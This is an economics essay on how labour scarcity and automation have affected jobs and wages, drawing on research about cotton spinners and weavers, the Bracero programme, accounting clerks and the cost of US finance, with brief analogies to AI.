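According to Acemoglu, whether Habakkuk's claim holds depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output from adding one more worker.

Suppose an orchard has 1,000 crates of fruit and each picker can bring in ten before the fruit spoils. A machine can pick 600 crates. With a hundred pickers, the machine adds nothing to the harvest. With fifty, it adds 500 crates. The machine also makes an extra picker less useful, since a fifty-first picker would add ten crates without it and none with it. Acemoglu calls this kind of technology strongly labour saving, and a shortage of workers encourages it.

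Now suppose the invention is a better ladder that lets each picker bring in twelve crates instead of ten. It adds 100 crates with fifty pickers but only 50 with twenty-five. The ladder makes each picker more productive, so it is strongly labour complementary, and a shortage of workers reduces the incentive to invent or buy it.

In symbols, let Y(L, θ) be the output of L workers using technology θ, where a higher θ means better technology. The sign of one quantity decides the matter:

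∂²Y / ∂L∂θ

The cross-derivative of output with respect to labour and technology measures how better technology changes the marginal product of labour, which is the output added by one more worker. Because the order of differentiation makes no difference, it also measures how the number of workers changes the gain in output from better technology. If it is negative, better technology reduces the output an extra worker adds, and having fewer workers increases the gain from better technology.

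Most standard models of economic growth assume that new technology raises the marginal product of labour, so in those models scarce labour slows technology down. Acemoglu notes that the long rise in wages also makes this assumption look more plausible in general, although labour-saving inventions can still raise wages in the long run. The British and American inventions that interested Habakkuk and Allen may have been labour saving while later ones were not. A labour shortage can also speed up technology in one industry and hold it back in another.

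Acemoglu also shows that a labour shortage can change how firms produce without making anyone richer. If competing firms already choose the technology that gives them the most output after paying for it, a small shift to another technology brings no net gain. Scarcity brings real progress only if something else is holding technology back, such as inventors not receiving the full benefit of their ideas.

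A shortage of lawyers would therefore have opposite effects on two AI products. A drafting assistant sold at a fixed fee per lawyer is like the ladder, since half as many lawyers means half as many customers. Software that lets clients do without a lawyer is like the picking machine, and would sell better. Demand also matters, because an assistant that doubles the number of contracts each lawyer can draft makes another lawyer more valuable while clients are waiting, but less valuable once they have all the contracts they want.

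### The Mississippi flood of 1927

This is hard to test historically because places with few workers usually differ in other ways too. The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides a better test. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards forced Black workers to labour and beat people who tried to leave. Many Black families moved to Chicago and other cities instead of returning to the plantations.

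Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied what the planters did next. They followed 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970, comparing flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before the flood. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones. Total population barely changed because white people moved in, but the planters had lost a particular group of workers whom they had been able to hold at low pay.

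Relative to 1925, farm equipment in 1930 was worth about as much in flooded counties as in the others. By 1940, Hornbeck and Naidu estimate, it was worth 46% to 81% more in the flooded counties, depending on which geographical differences they allow for, and the gap kept growing. Farms there also became larger. If planters had only replaced what the water destroyed, the gap should have opened at once and then closed. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed no similar change. The estimates for later decades are less certain, since much else was changing in the South by then.

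The planters tried hard to get their workers back, land values did not jump, and one of the largest plantation companies reported no rise in profits. Under Acemoglu's theory, we would expect this when machines are a second-best response to losing workers. The machines already existed, so the flood is evidence that scarce labour speeds up adoption, but it provides little evidence about whether it leads to invention.

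### The end of the Bracero programme

The Bracero agreements let American farms hire Mexican workers for a season at a time, almost half a million a year at their height. The US government ended them on 31 December 1964 to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found no such benefit. They measured each state's exposure by the Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955, and compared wages and employment in high- and low-exposure states before and after 1964. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas. These states lost roughly a third of their hired seasonal labour.

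In a state where braceros made up 30% of the workforce, Clemens and colleagues calculate that wages should have risen by about 12% if farms changed nothing, or by about 3% if they could only buy more of the equipment they already used. The data rule out both increases. Farm wages rose no faster in states that had relied on braceros than elsewhere, and the number of American seasonal workers did not grow to replace the braceros.

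Their explanation is that farms switched methods. Machines that roughly doubled each worker's tomato harvest had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few farms used them. California's growers adopted them very quickly once the braceros had gone, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not.

A simple example shows why wages need not rise when workers leave. Suppose 700 workers farm 1,000 acres. Picking by hand takes one worker per acre, and picking by machine takes one worker for every four acres. Everyone has work if 600 acres are picked by hand and 400 by machine. If 210 workers leave, the remaining 490 can still cover all the land by picking 320 acres by hand and 680 by machine. Each hand picker still works one acre and each machine worker still covers four, so no worker has become more valuable to an employer and pay stays the same.

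Farmers had no good machines for crops such as lettuce, strawberries and asparagus. In the exposed states, output of five of six major crops without such machines fell substantially, and the decline lasted. Scarcity therefore led to rapid mechanisation where a suitable machine already existed and to smaller harvests where none did.

Clemens and colleagues call their evidence on technology suggestive, and they checked other explanations. One is that unauthorised workers replaced the braceros, but border arrests did not rise much in the few years after the programme ended. Another is that farm lobbies stopped defending the programme once they had machines, but the states that relied on it went on supporting it in Congress.

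This complicates Mokyr's reassurance that the real worry is too few workers. A shortage can protect workers from unemployment without raising their pay, if employers can turn to a machine that is good enough. How quickly employers do so depends on how much work the machine can already do.

### Ageing and robots

The link between ageing and robots fits Acemoglu's condition well. A robot that welds car bodies does a welder's job, so it is worth more when welders are hard to find. On its own, the link is weaker evidence than the farm studies. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that ageing mattered in Germany, Japan and South Korea, but these countries also make a lot of cars, and car factories use many robots whatever the age of their staff.

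Retirees also go on buying things after they stop working, so a firm in an ageing country can lose staff while its sales hold up. This gives the firm a strong reason to automate, but only in the jobs that people are leaving, so retirement wouldn't explain why a firm automated entry-level work.

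## Cotton spinners and weavers

Cotton has the longest good record of what happens when machines take over a trade, starting with spinning. Around 1770, people spun most British yarn, whether cotton, wool or flax, on wheels at home. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun by hand. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. Spinning probably occupied more people than any other work outside farming. Historians still dispute what it paid, but women could fit it around other jobs, and at some times of year it was the only paid work available.

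### The end of hand spinning

Early spinning machines ran on muscle, and later ones on water or steam. Schneider estimates that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century, 2,000 hours on the "mule" that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. The first figure works out to more than 500 hours a pound. Both sides in the dispute over spinners' wages assume that a pound took a day or two, so the figure presumably refers to very fine yarn. The gain was probably smaller on coarse yarn.

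The mills took on few of the women who lost this work. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of them were men and boys. Schneider estimates that about 7.5% of the population needed to find other work.

Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider searched more than 200 written sources for reports of what work women could get. Around 1770, Arthur Young found plenty of work for women on his tours of England, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797, another investigator, Frederick Eden, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In the 1830s, a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, surveyed parishes. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 14% reported none, and 19%, partly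 overlapping with the first group, reported that the work was seasonal.

Schneider also compared the parishes that appear in both Young's books and the survey. Around 1770 women could find work in all of them, and only one had little or irregular work. More than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.

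The survey can't prove that machines caused the shortage. Population had grown quickly, farm prices had fallen after the Napoleonic Wars, and parish officials may have had reasons to describe their villages as poor. But officials in a number of parishes brought up the loss of spinning unprompted, and other witnesses agreed with them. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who in the 1820s blamed machinery for the misery of a Cotswold village where women had spun wool for the blanket makers of Witney.

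Older histories are more optimistic. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, wrote in 1919 that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after 1779 because the growing cotton trade soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced. That may well be true of Lancashire, where a family that lost its spinning could take up weaving, but it doesn't fit the parishes in the south of England, where wool spinning disappeared and no cotton weaving replaced it.

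The effects on families depended on who lived in the household and what other work the district offered, and they lasted from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s, according to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier working paper on the same evidence. Allen thinks farm labourers' families lived on potatoes and porridge because wives had lost their earnings, although people at the time blamed large families. Schneider suspects that this loss of work also helps explain why British women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. Parishes reported that no work was available, which is hard to reconcile with some historians' argument that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure.

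### Handloom weavers

Once machines had made yarn cheap, weaving became the bottleneck in making cloth. Weavers worked at home on handlooms for manufacturers who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have at that ratio. Many people took up weaving, including many former spinners. By the early nineteenth century, Allen says, one in ten British men wove cotton. The table shows Allen's figures, to the nearest thousand, for handloom weavers and the power looms that replaced them.

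| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | none | 37,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

The weavers' good pay didn't last. Acemoglu and Johnson rely on a wage series that G. H. Wood compiled in 1910, in which a handloom weaver's weekly pay falls from 240d in 1806 to 99d in 1820 and 75d in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned 121d in 1806 and 124d in 1820, so in fourteen years the weavers went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to about a fifth less. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.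 The weavers who gave evidence wanted help from Parliament and may have exaggerated, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

The dates only partly fit the usual explanation that the power loom ruined the weavers, as given in MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). By 1820 weavers had already lost almost 60% of their 1806 pay, while power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth.

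Two other things help to explain the early fall. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and the number of weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. Weavers also received what was left of the cloth's price after the yarn and the manufacturer's costs, so a modest fall in that price cut their earnings sharply. By Allen's figures, a standard piece of printer's cloth sold for about 300d in the good years and would have sold for 245d if weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage. An 18% fall in the price was enough to wipe out nearly half of a weaver's earnings. The power loom hurt weavers mostly after 1820, when its share of the cloth rose to 55% in twelve years and kept their pay from recovering.

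Allen argues that hand weavers' high pay in their golden age brought about the machine that replaced them. Edmund Cartwright put about £30,000 into power looms from the 1780s without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks patented a better design in 1802, but it averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because factories ran longer hours, the women who tended the looms earned less than hand weavers, and a new machine for preparing the yarn let one weaver with an assistant mind two looms. Allen finds that Horrocks's loom needed 33 passes a minute to break even when hand weavers earned their golden-age pay. If they had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 70, and no loom was that fast until around 1820.

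Irish linen gives some support to this. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's weavers were still working by hand in the 1840s, for much lower wages than in Britain. The looms spread there only in the 1850s, after death and emigration in the famine had made labour scarcer. But in Britain, most factories bought their power looms after 1820, when hand weavers' wages were lower than they had been for decades. Scarce labour can explain why the first, slow looms were worth running, but by the time the scarcity had passed, looms had improved enough to compete with cheap labour too.

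The power loom's effect on a weaver's output is less clear. Going by Allen's speeds, a weaver minding two looms of the 1822 design for 72 hours a week made about three and a half times as much cloth as a good hand weaver working 47.5 hours, partly because of the longer hours. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian David Landes's estimate that by the mid-1820s a boy with two looms could do up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver.

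Historians also disagree about why so few weavers left. Landes blamed obstinacy, as many would not give up their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the lack of other work. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, and most early factory workers were women and children. Machines had already taken over spinning, and factory owners reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a local rival.

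Because they stayed, the number of handloom weavers barely fell before the 1830s, and in 1820 the headcount alone would have made the trade look healthy. But between 1835 and 1845 the number fell by about 11% a year, much faster than people retire.

### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo changed his mind about machines while the weavers' pay was collapsing. The first edition of his *Principles*, in 1817, did not mention that machinery might harm workers, and that year he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that it could. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. The third edition, in 1821, added a chapter, "On Machinery", warning that replacing labour with machines often injures the labouring class. In a letter that year he went further, writing that if machinery could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour,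 which is roughly the case that worries Amodei.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. From 1819 he sat on the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, where he would have heard how many people could not live on their wages. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, known as the Peterloo Massacre, and discontent among the weavers was part of the background. The evidence is circumstantial, and Acemoglu and Johnson say nobody has found the moment when he changed his view.

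In the same chapter, Ricardo imagines a capitalist who moves half of his workers from producing food and other necessities to building a machine. His profit can be just as high afterwards, but he has less to pay wages with the following year. An investment can therefore suit the owner while lowering the economy's total output, much as the $48,000 tool did in the earlier example. Mokyr reads the chapter as less gloomy than it looks, because he thinks Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise saving in the long run, and with it the demand for labour.

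### Engels' pause

British workers in general, not just weavers, gained little for several decades. In a 2009 article, Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Allen estimated there that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only about 12%. Most of the difference went to the owners of capital.

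Estimates of the pause's length depend on which wage and price data they use. Acemoglu and Johnson compare four estimates of the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833, which are 8%, 13%, 21% and 40%. The highest uses the economic historian Gregory Clark's wage and price series, in which real wages rise from the 1810s. With the price index that Allen prefers, they stay roughly flat until the late 1820s or the 1830s. Historians widely agree that real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, but they can still disagree about when workers in particular places and trades began to benefit. In cotton factories, real wages hardly rose between 1820 and 1850.

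Average earnings can also hide opposite movements. In Lancashire, building labourers' real earnings rose steadily from 1770 while farm labourers' hardly changed, and by the mid-nineteenth century a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver. Allen thinks the long argument over living standards in the Industrial Revolution is really about this widening gap.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a tenth of workers are weavers who earn 2 each and everybody else earns 1, so the average is 1.1. If the weavers' pay falls to 0.5 and everybody else gets a 10% rise, the average falls by more than 5%, to 1.04, even though nine workers in ten are better off. A flat average is therefore a poor guide to how many people lost.

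Some of the pause may have had little to do with machines. Mokyr points to bad harvests, the effect of the Napoleonic Wars on grain prices, and the fastest population growth Britain had ever seen, all of which would have held real wages down anyway.

Explanations for why the pause ended vary too. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise new kinds of work, which they say began with the railways of the 1830s and became common only after about 1850. They also stress workers' power. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, instead argues that factory wages stagnated for decades until technical skills and training became standardised, then rose sharply (Bessen 2015). A weaver whose skill is useful in only one mill can't threaten to leave for another. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how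 much each contributed.

### A century of growing employment in American mills

Bessen's American figures show a much better outcome from the power loom, which American factories began using in 1814. During the nineteenth century, machines removed about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) reports that labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the same period, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Employment grew for about a century and then shrank. Mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

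Whether jobs grow or shrink depends on how elastic demand is. To explain why the elasticity of demand for one product would change, Bessen draws on the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value different uses of the same thing differently. A person's first set of clothes is worth a great deal to them, a second set less, and curtains less still. They buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price.

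If F(p) is the share of all possible uses that are worth less than the price p, then the amount that people buy is 1 − F(p) of the maximum. With wages constant, the price elasticity of demand is

ε = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p)),

where f(p) measures how many uses are worth almost exactly the current price. Those are the purchases that a slightly lower price would add. The bottom of the fraction is what people already buy. When cloth is expensive they buy very little, so even a few extra purchases are a large percentage increase. When it is cheap they already buy nearly all the cloth they have any use for, and a further price cut adds almost nothing.

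Suppose a town could use up to 1,000 yards of cloth a day, with the value of those yards spread evenly from 0 to 100 cents each. Weavers earn 100 cents a day and labour is the only cost, so the price of a yard is 100 cents divided by the number of yards each weaver makes a day.

| Yards per weaver per day | Price per yard (cents) | Yards sold per day | Price elasticity | Weavers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
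| 1.25 | 80 | 200 | 4.00 | 160 |
| 2 | 50 | 500 | 1.00 | 250 |
| 5 | 20 | 800 | 0.25 | 160 |
| 10 | 10 | 900 | 0.11 | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | 950 | 0.05 | 48 |

Better looms first raise employment from 160 to 250. The next improvement returns it to 160, and after that every doubling of output per weaver eliminates nearly half of the remaining jobs. The technology improves in the same way throughout, but buyers run out of uses for cloth.

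Faster progress therefore isn't necessarily worse for jobs. While demand is elastic, faster productivity growth makes employment grow faster, though it also brings forward the point at which employment starts to fall.

Bessen proves that the same thing happens if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution instead of an even spread. In each case, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it. But if the values followed a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very valuable uses, the elasticity would be the same at every price, and jobs would keep growing or shrinking indefinitely.

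### How well the model fits

Bessen fitted the model to American data on cloth, steel and motor vehicles. He assumed a lognormal distribution and, for each product, used labour productivity alone to explain how much people buy. The table shows his estimates of the price elasticity at the start and end of each series.

| Product | Early year | Elasticity | Late year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
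| Cotton and synthetic cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | 1995 | 0.02 |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | 1982 | 0.16 |
| Motor vehicles | 1910 | 6.77 | 2007 | 0.15 |

Steel and cars went through the same stages later. Steel consumption grew after American firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and car sales grew after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. In both industries, jobs increased for decades before they declined.

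In the fitted curves, productivity accounts for at least 98% of the variation in consumption per person. Such a close fit is unsurprising because both series mostly rise, over 185 years for cloth, and a curve with three adjustable numbers usually fits such data well. Bessen estimated these elasticities from productivity, assuming that prices fall in proportion to it. That is a good approximation for cloth, where the two moved closely together, but a worse one for steel after 1974, when energy and materials became much more expensive.

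Rising incomes are a harder problem for the price explanation, because richer people buy more cloth whatever it costs. Americans were about thirty times richer per head in 2011 than in 1810. Bessen answers that output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold over the same period and real prices fell by a similar factor, so price probably mattered more than income. His model allows for both, but their effects are difficult to separate because rising incomes and falling prices both pushed demand up for two centuries.

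The United States had about fourteen times as many people in 1900 as in 1800, so some of the growth in weaving jobs would have happened even if each person had bought no more cloth. Bessen's employment figures account for this by multiplying his estimate of demand per person by the population, adjusting for imports, and dividing by annual output per worker. Few rich countries can now expect their populations to grow as America's did, so the American mills may be a weaker precedent for AI. Some of the early factory jobs also replaced spinning and weaving that American families had done at home, which job counts would not include.

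Foreign competition explains part of the decline. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, an earlier paper on the same data, compares actual job losses with those the model predicts from productivity and demand alone. American cloth mills lost 334,000 production jobs between 1950 and 2011. The model accounts for 71% of those losses, but only 35% of the losses after 1995. By then American clothing manufacturers, which had bought much of the cloth, were losing sales to foreign ones. In steel, the model accounts for 80% of the jobs lost between 1950 and 2011.

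These three industries may not be typical. Each began with an expensive product that a great many people wanted, which is why they grew so large and left such good records. Bessen says that the rise and fall of jobs is common across manufacturing, but an industry whose customers were already satisfied when the machines came would not have had the initial rise. He applies the same reasoning to AI, which he expects to create jobs where it meets large unmet needs and to remove them where customers already have most of what they want.

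His model assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them entirely. He pointed out in 2018 that complete replacement had almost never happened. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. He also meant the argument to apply for only 10 or 20 years, because AI might later replace many more occupations outright and markets that are still growing might become saturated.

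Weavers stayed necessary for a long time. As machines took over more of the tasks, the skill of keeping several looms running at once became more valuable, and weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers in the late nineteenth century. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, finds that much of the saving in labour came from knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, rather than from new inventions. If so, weavers were partly responsible for the gain in productivity, which may have helped them claim a share of it.

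### Who gained and who lost

Machines did not create a permanent shortage of work in the economy as a whole. Schneider and Vipond (2023) say in *The Past and Future of Work* that technology has created more jobs than it has destroyed over the last two hundred years. Acemoglu and Johnson also find no mass unemployment in early nineteenth-century Britain. This seems to conflict with Schneider's evidence on the spinners, perhaps partly because of who counts as unemployed. A woman who had spun in the winter and helped with the harvest in the summer could lose half her income without a historian of men's wages counting her as unemployed.

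Even within the cotton trade, pay fell at first while employment grew. The number of people working in British cotton factories or on handlooms rose from 274,000 in 1806 to about 366,000 in 1820. Over the same years, the average weekly wage in the trade fell from about 200d to 108d.

Much of the gain went to people who bought cloth, many of whom were not British. Cotton goods made up 42% of the value of Britain's exports in 1814–16, up from 6% thirty years earlier. British workers also benefited from cheaper clothes, but clothing was a small part of their spending.

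Factory owners did well, though perhaps less spectacularly than people often suppose. Richard Arkwright became very rich from spinning machinery, while Crompton, whose mule was at least as important, died poor. Allen cites an estimate of about 13% a year for the average return on capital in cotton, which is good but lower than one would expect if owners had kept most of the gain. Competition between the many mills pushed prices down.

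The growth in demand also harmed people outside Britain. The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Growers relied on enslaved people and forced large numbers of them to move across the Deep South. Acemoglu and Johnson note that many economic histories of the cotton boom leave this out. The wage figures and the price of cloth do not reflect the harm to enslaved people either.

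Lasting pay rises came late for workers. Handloom weavers earned more for about twenty years and then lost nearly all their income. British factory workers' pay rose little until about 1850, and American weavers gained most towards the end of the century. Most of the people who had lost their work to the first machines were dead by 1850, when a spinner who was thirty in 1780 would have been a hundred.

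English bootmaking declined more gradually than handloom weaving. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes a study of the trade that draws on more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. As the industry mechanised, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but few established bootmakers lost their places. The trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. This happened slowly enough for the older men to retire, whereas handloom weavers lost two thirds of their jobs in ten years. Anthropic describes weaker growth of entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, which so far looks more like bootmaking than weaving.

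## Accountants, bankers and scientists before AI

Historians can work out how far weavers' productivity rose because a yard of cloth is much the same whoever weaves it. There is no equally good unit for an accountant's advice or a scientist's discovery. Economists have still found ways to estimate what happened after computers reached accounts departments, banks and laboratories, decades before generative AI. Firms employed fewer clerks, American finance cost its customers about as much per dollar it handled as before, and chip makers needed more and more researchers to keep improving chips at the same percentage rate.

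### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, American accounting clerks spent much of their time recording transactions, reconciling bank statements and compiling tables. Stock and inventory clerks checked goods against specifications, kept inventories up to date and computed prices. Much of the work in both jobs followed explicit rules, which made it well suited to computers. Yet David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT found in *Expertise* (2025) that the two occupations then moved in opposite directions. The table shows their estimates, which are based on census data and adjusted for inflation.

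| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks became 32% fewer and 39% better paid. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13%.

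Autor and Thompson explain this by treating a job as a bundle of tasks that employers can't easily split up. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows why each cost arose. A worker must therefore be able to do every task in the job that hasn't been automated. People who can do hard tasks can also do easier ones, but not the reverse, so only those who can do the hardest remaining tasks qualify.

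Scanners and software took over the hard part of an inventory clerk's job, tracking stock and calculating prices, and left the counting, weighing and shelving. If only 100 of a town's 1,000 job seekers can do the calculations, a warehouse has to pay extra for that skill. Once a scanner does them, all 1,000 can do the job and the warehouse no longer has to pay extra. More people get work, but the clerks who had the skill lose the advantage it gave them.

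Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the problem-solving, such as working out why two accounts disagree. A clerk who was quick with ledgers but poor at solving these problems used to be worth employing. Now only the problem-solving is worth paying for, and a clerk who is good at it can spend the whole day on it. Fewer people qualify for the job, and those who do earn more.

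The effect of automating a task on workers depends on how hard the task is compared with the rest of their job. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skilled task for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads could help the professor and lower the assistant's pay. The premise that people must stay necessary is therefore incomplete, because both jobs would still need a person but almost anybody could do the assistant's.

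Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, using the vocabulary of official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task takes. They treated a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare in ordinary English and appears mostly in one field, such as plumbing or engineering. They then compared the descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new.

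*Beyond Job Displacement*, a shorter essay by Autor and Thompson on the same research, reports as its main result that when an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), its pay rose by 18%. Employment tended to fall in those occupations and to rise where expertise had fallen. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks employed more people and paid more, while those that lost tasks employed fewer people, though their pay didn't fall.

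Rare words are a rough guide to difficulty, since some trades have more jargon than others. The reason the number of accounting clerks fell is more doubtful. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, so better tools alone would not shrink an occupation. They acknowledge in a footnote that demand for bookkeeping may instead have been saturated, as American demand for cloth eventually was.

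The rise in pay suggests that saturation isn't the full explanation, because falling demand for a kind of worker usually pushes pay down. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If five clerks earn $10 an hour and five earn $16, the average is $13, and it becomes $16 if the lower-paid five leave. The census figures don't follow individuals, so they can't show how much of the 39% increase went to people who were already clerks in 1980.

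Demand must also explain part of the growth in inventory clerks' jobs. A larger pool of applicants creates jobs only if somebody wants more goods moved, and online shopping meant that retailers did. Autor and Thompson mention Amazon, which was hiring on a huge scale while its systems took most of the thinking out of warehouse work. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, so an occupation that grew as it came to need less skill could later shrink as the remaining jobs become more technical and better paid.

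### Bookkeepers lost and accountants gained

VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, went on sale in 1979. Until then, anyone who changed one assumption in a budget, such as the interest rate, had to recalculate by hand every figure that depended on it. In 2015 the American radio programme Planet Money reported that about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks' jobs had disappeared since 1980, while 600,000 accountants' jobs had appeared. People often repeat these figures as evidence that automating the dull part of a profession enlarges the rest of it.

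Official statistics confirm that bookkeeping jobs fell and accounting jobs rose, but they do not show the popular story's net gain of 200,000 jobs. The US Labor Department's survey of households counted about 1.97 million bookkeepers and accounting clerks and 1.1 million accountants and auditors in 1983. By 2018 there were roughly 1.1 million clerks and 1.9 million accountants, so the total stayed at about three million.

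Total American employment grew by more than half over those 35 years. Accountants rose from about 1.1% of workers to 1.2%, so most of the growth in their numbers kept pace with total employment. Clerks and accountants together fell from about 3% of workers to less than 2%.

The estimated fall in the number of clerks depends on the source. It is about 850,000 in the household survey but about 510,000 in Autor and Thompson's census figures, which start from a lower number in 1980. The Labor Department's other main count, which relies mostly on employers and counts jobs rather than people, had about 1.7 million bookkeeping and accounting clerks in 2018. Comparing that figure with the household survey's for 1983 would give a fall of less than 300,000. People also describe their own occupations in household surveys, so some of the new accountants may be bookkeepers who call themselves accountants.

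The spreadsheet was only one cause of these changes. Payroll and bookkeeping software replaced clerks more directly, and new laws created work for accountants. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, required American public companies to assess their internal financial controls.

The gains and losses mostly went to different people. In 1983 women made up about nine in ten of the clerks but fewer than four in ten accountants. Accountants also usually needed a degree.

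Much of the gain in bookkeeping seems to have gone into employing fewer clerks, and some into more analysis. Comparing twenty versions of a budget can lead to a better decision, but businesses don't publish their budgets, so no statistic records the improvement. Some of the extra analysis benefited one party at another's expense. An accountant who uses the time saved to find a way to cut a client's tax bill earns a fee, but other taxpayers have to make up the difference or accept fewer public services. Businesses got cheaper accounts, and competition should have led them to pass some of the saving on to their customers, though no data series shows how much.

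### What finance costs

Finance is almost pure information work, and it bought computers early and in enormous quantities. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, therefore expected its services to have become much cheaper. His method was to treat the whole industry as one business that turns people's savings into loans, shares and bank balances, and to ask what it charges per dollar:

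unit cost = income of the finance industry ÷ financial assets it looks after.

The industry's income is its wages plus its profits, which is what the rest of society pays for it. The assets are household credit, the debt and shares of ordinary firms, and money-like holdings such as bank deposits. Philippon added these up without weights because he found that a dollar of each cost about the same to provide.

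He also counted them on the books of households and non-financial firms, not on those of banks and funds. Suppose a bank lends a family $200,000 for a house and sells the loan to a fund, which uses it as security to borrow from another bank. The same loan now backs several entries in the industry's books, but the family has still borrowed only $200,000. Counting every entry would make finance look more productive each time it lengthened the chain of lending.

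Philippon (2015), in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, estimated the cost at 1.5% to 2% a year and found no lasting fall over 130 years. Philippon (2016), in *Finance, Productivity, and Distribution*, extended the data to 2015 and still found about 2%. At that rate, savers earned on average about two percentage points less than borrowers paid, and the family's $200,000 loan cost about $4,000 a year to arrange and maintain.

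Finance still grew from 4.8% of American GDP in 1980 to 7.6% in 2006, then settled at about 7%, according to *The Evolution of Financial Services in the United States* (Greenwood, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2025). That share equals the unit cost multiplied by the ratio of assets to GDP. With the unit cost constant at 2%, the rise from 4.8% to 7.6% means that assets grew from 2.4 to 3.8 times GDP. A lower price can't explain this growth, because the price hadn't fallen. In cotton, by contrast, cheaper cloth attracted new buyers.

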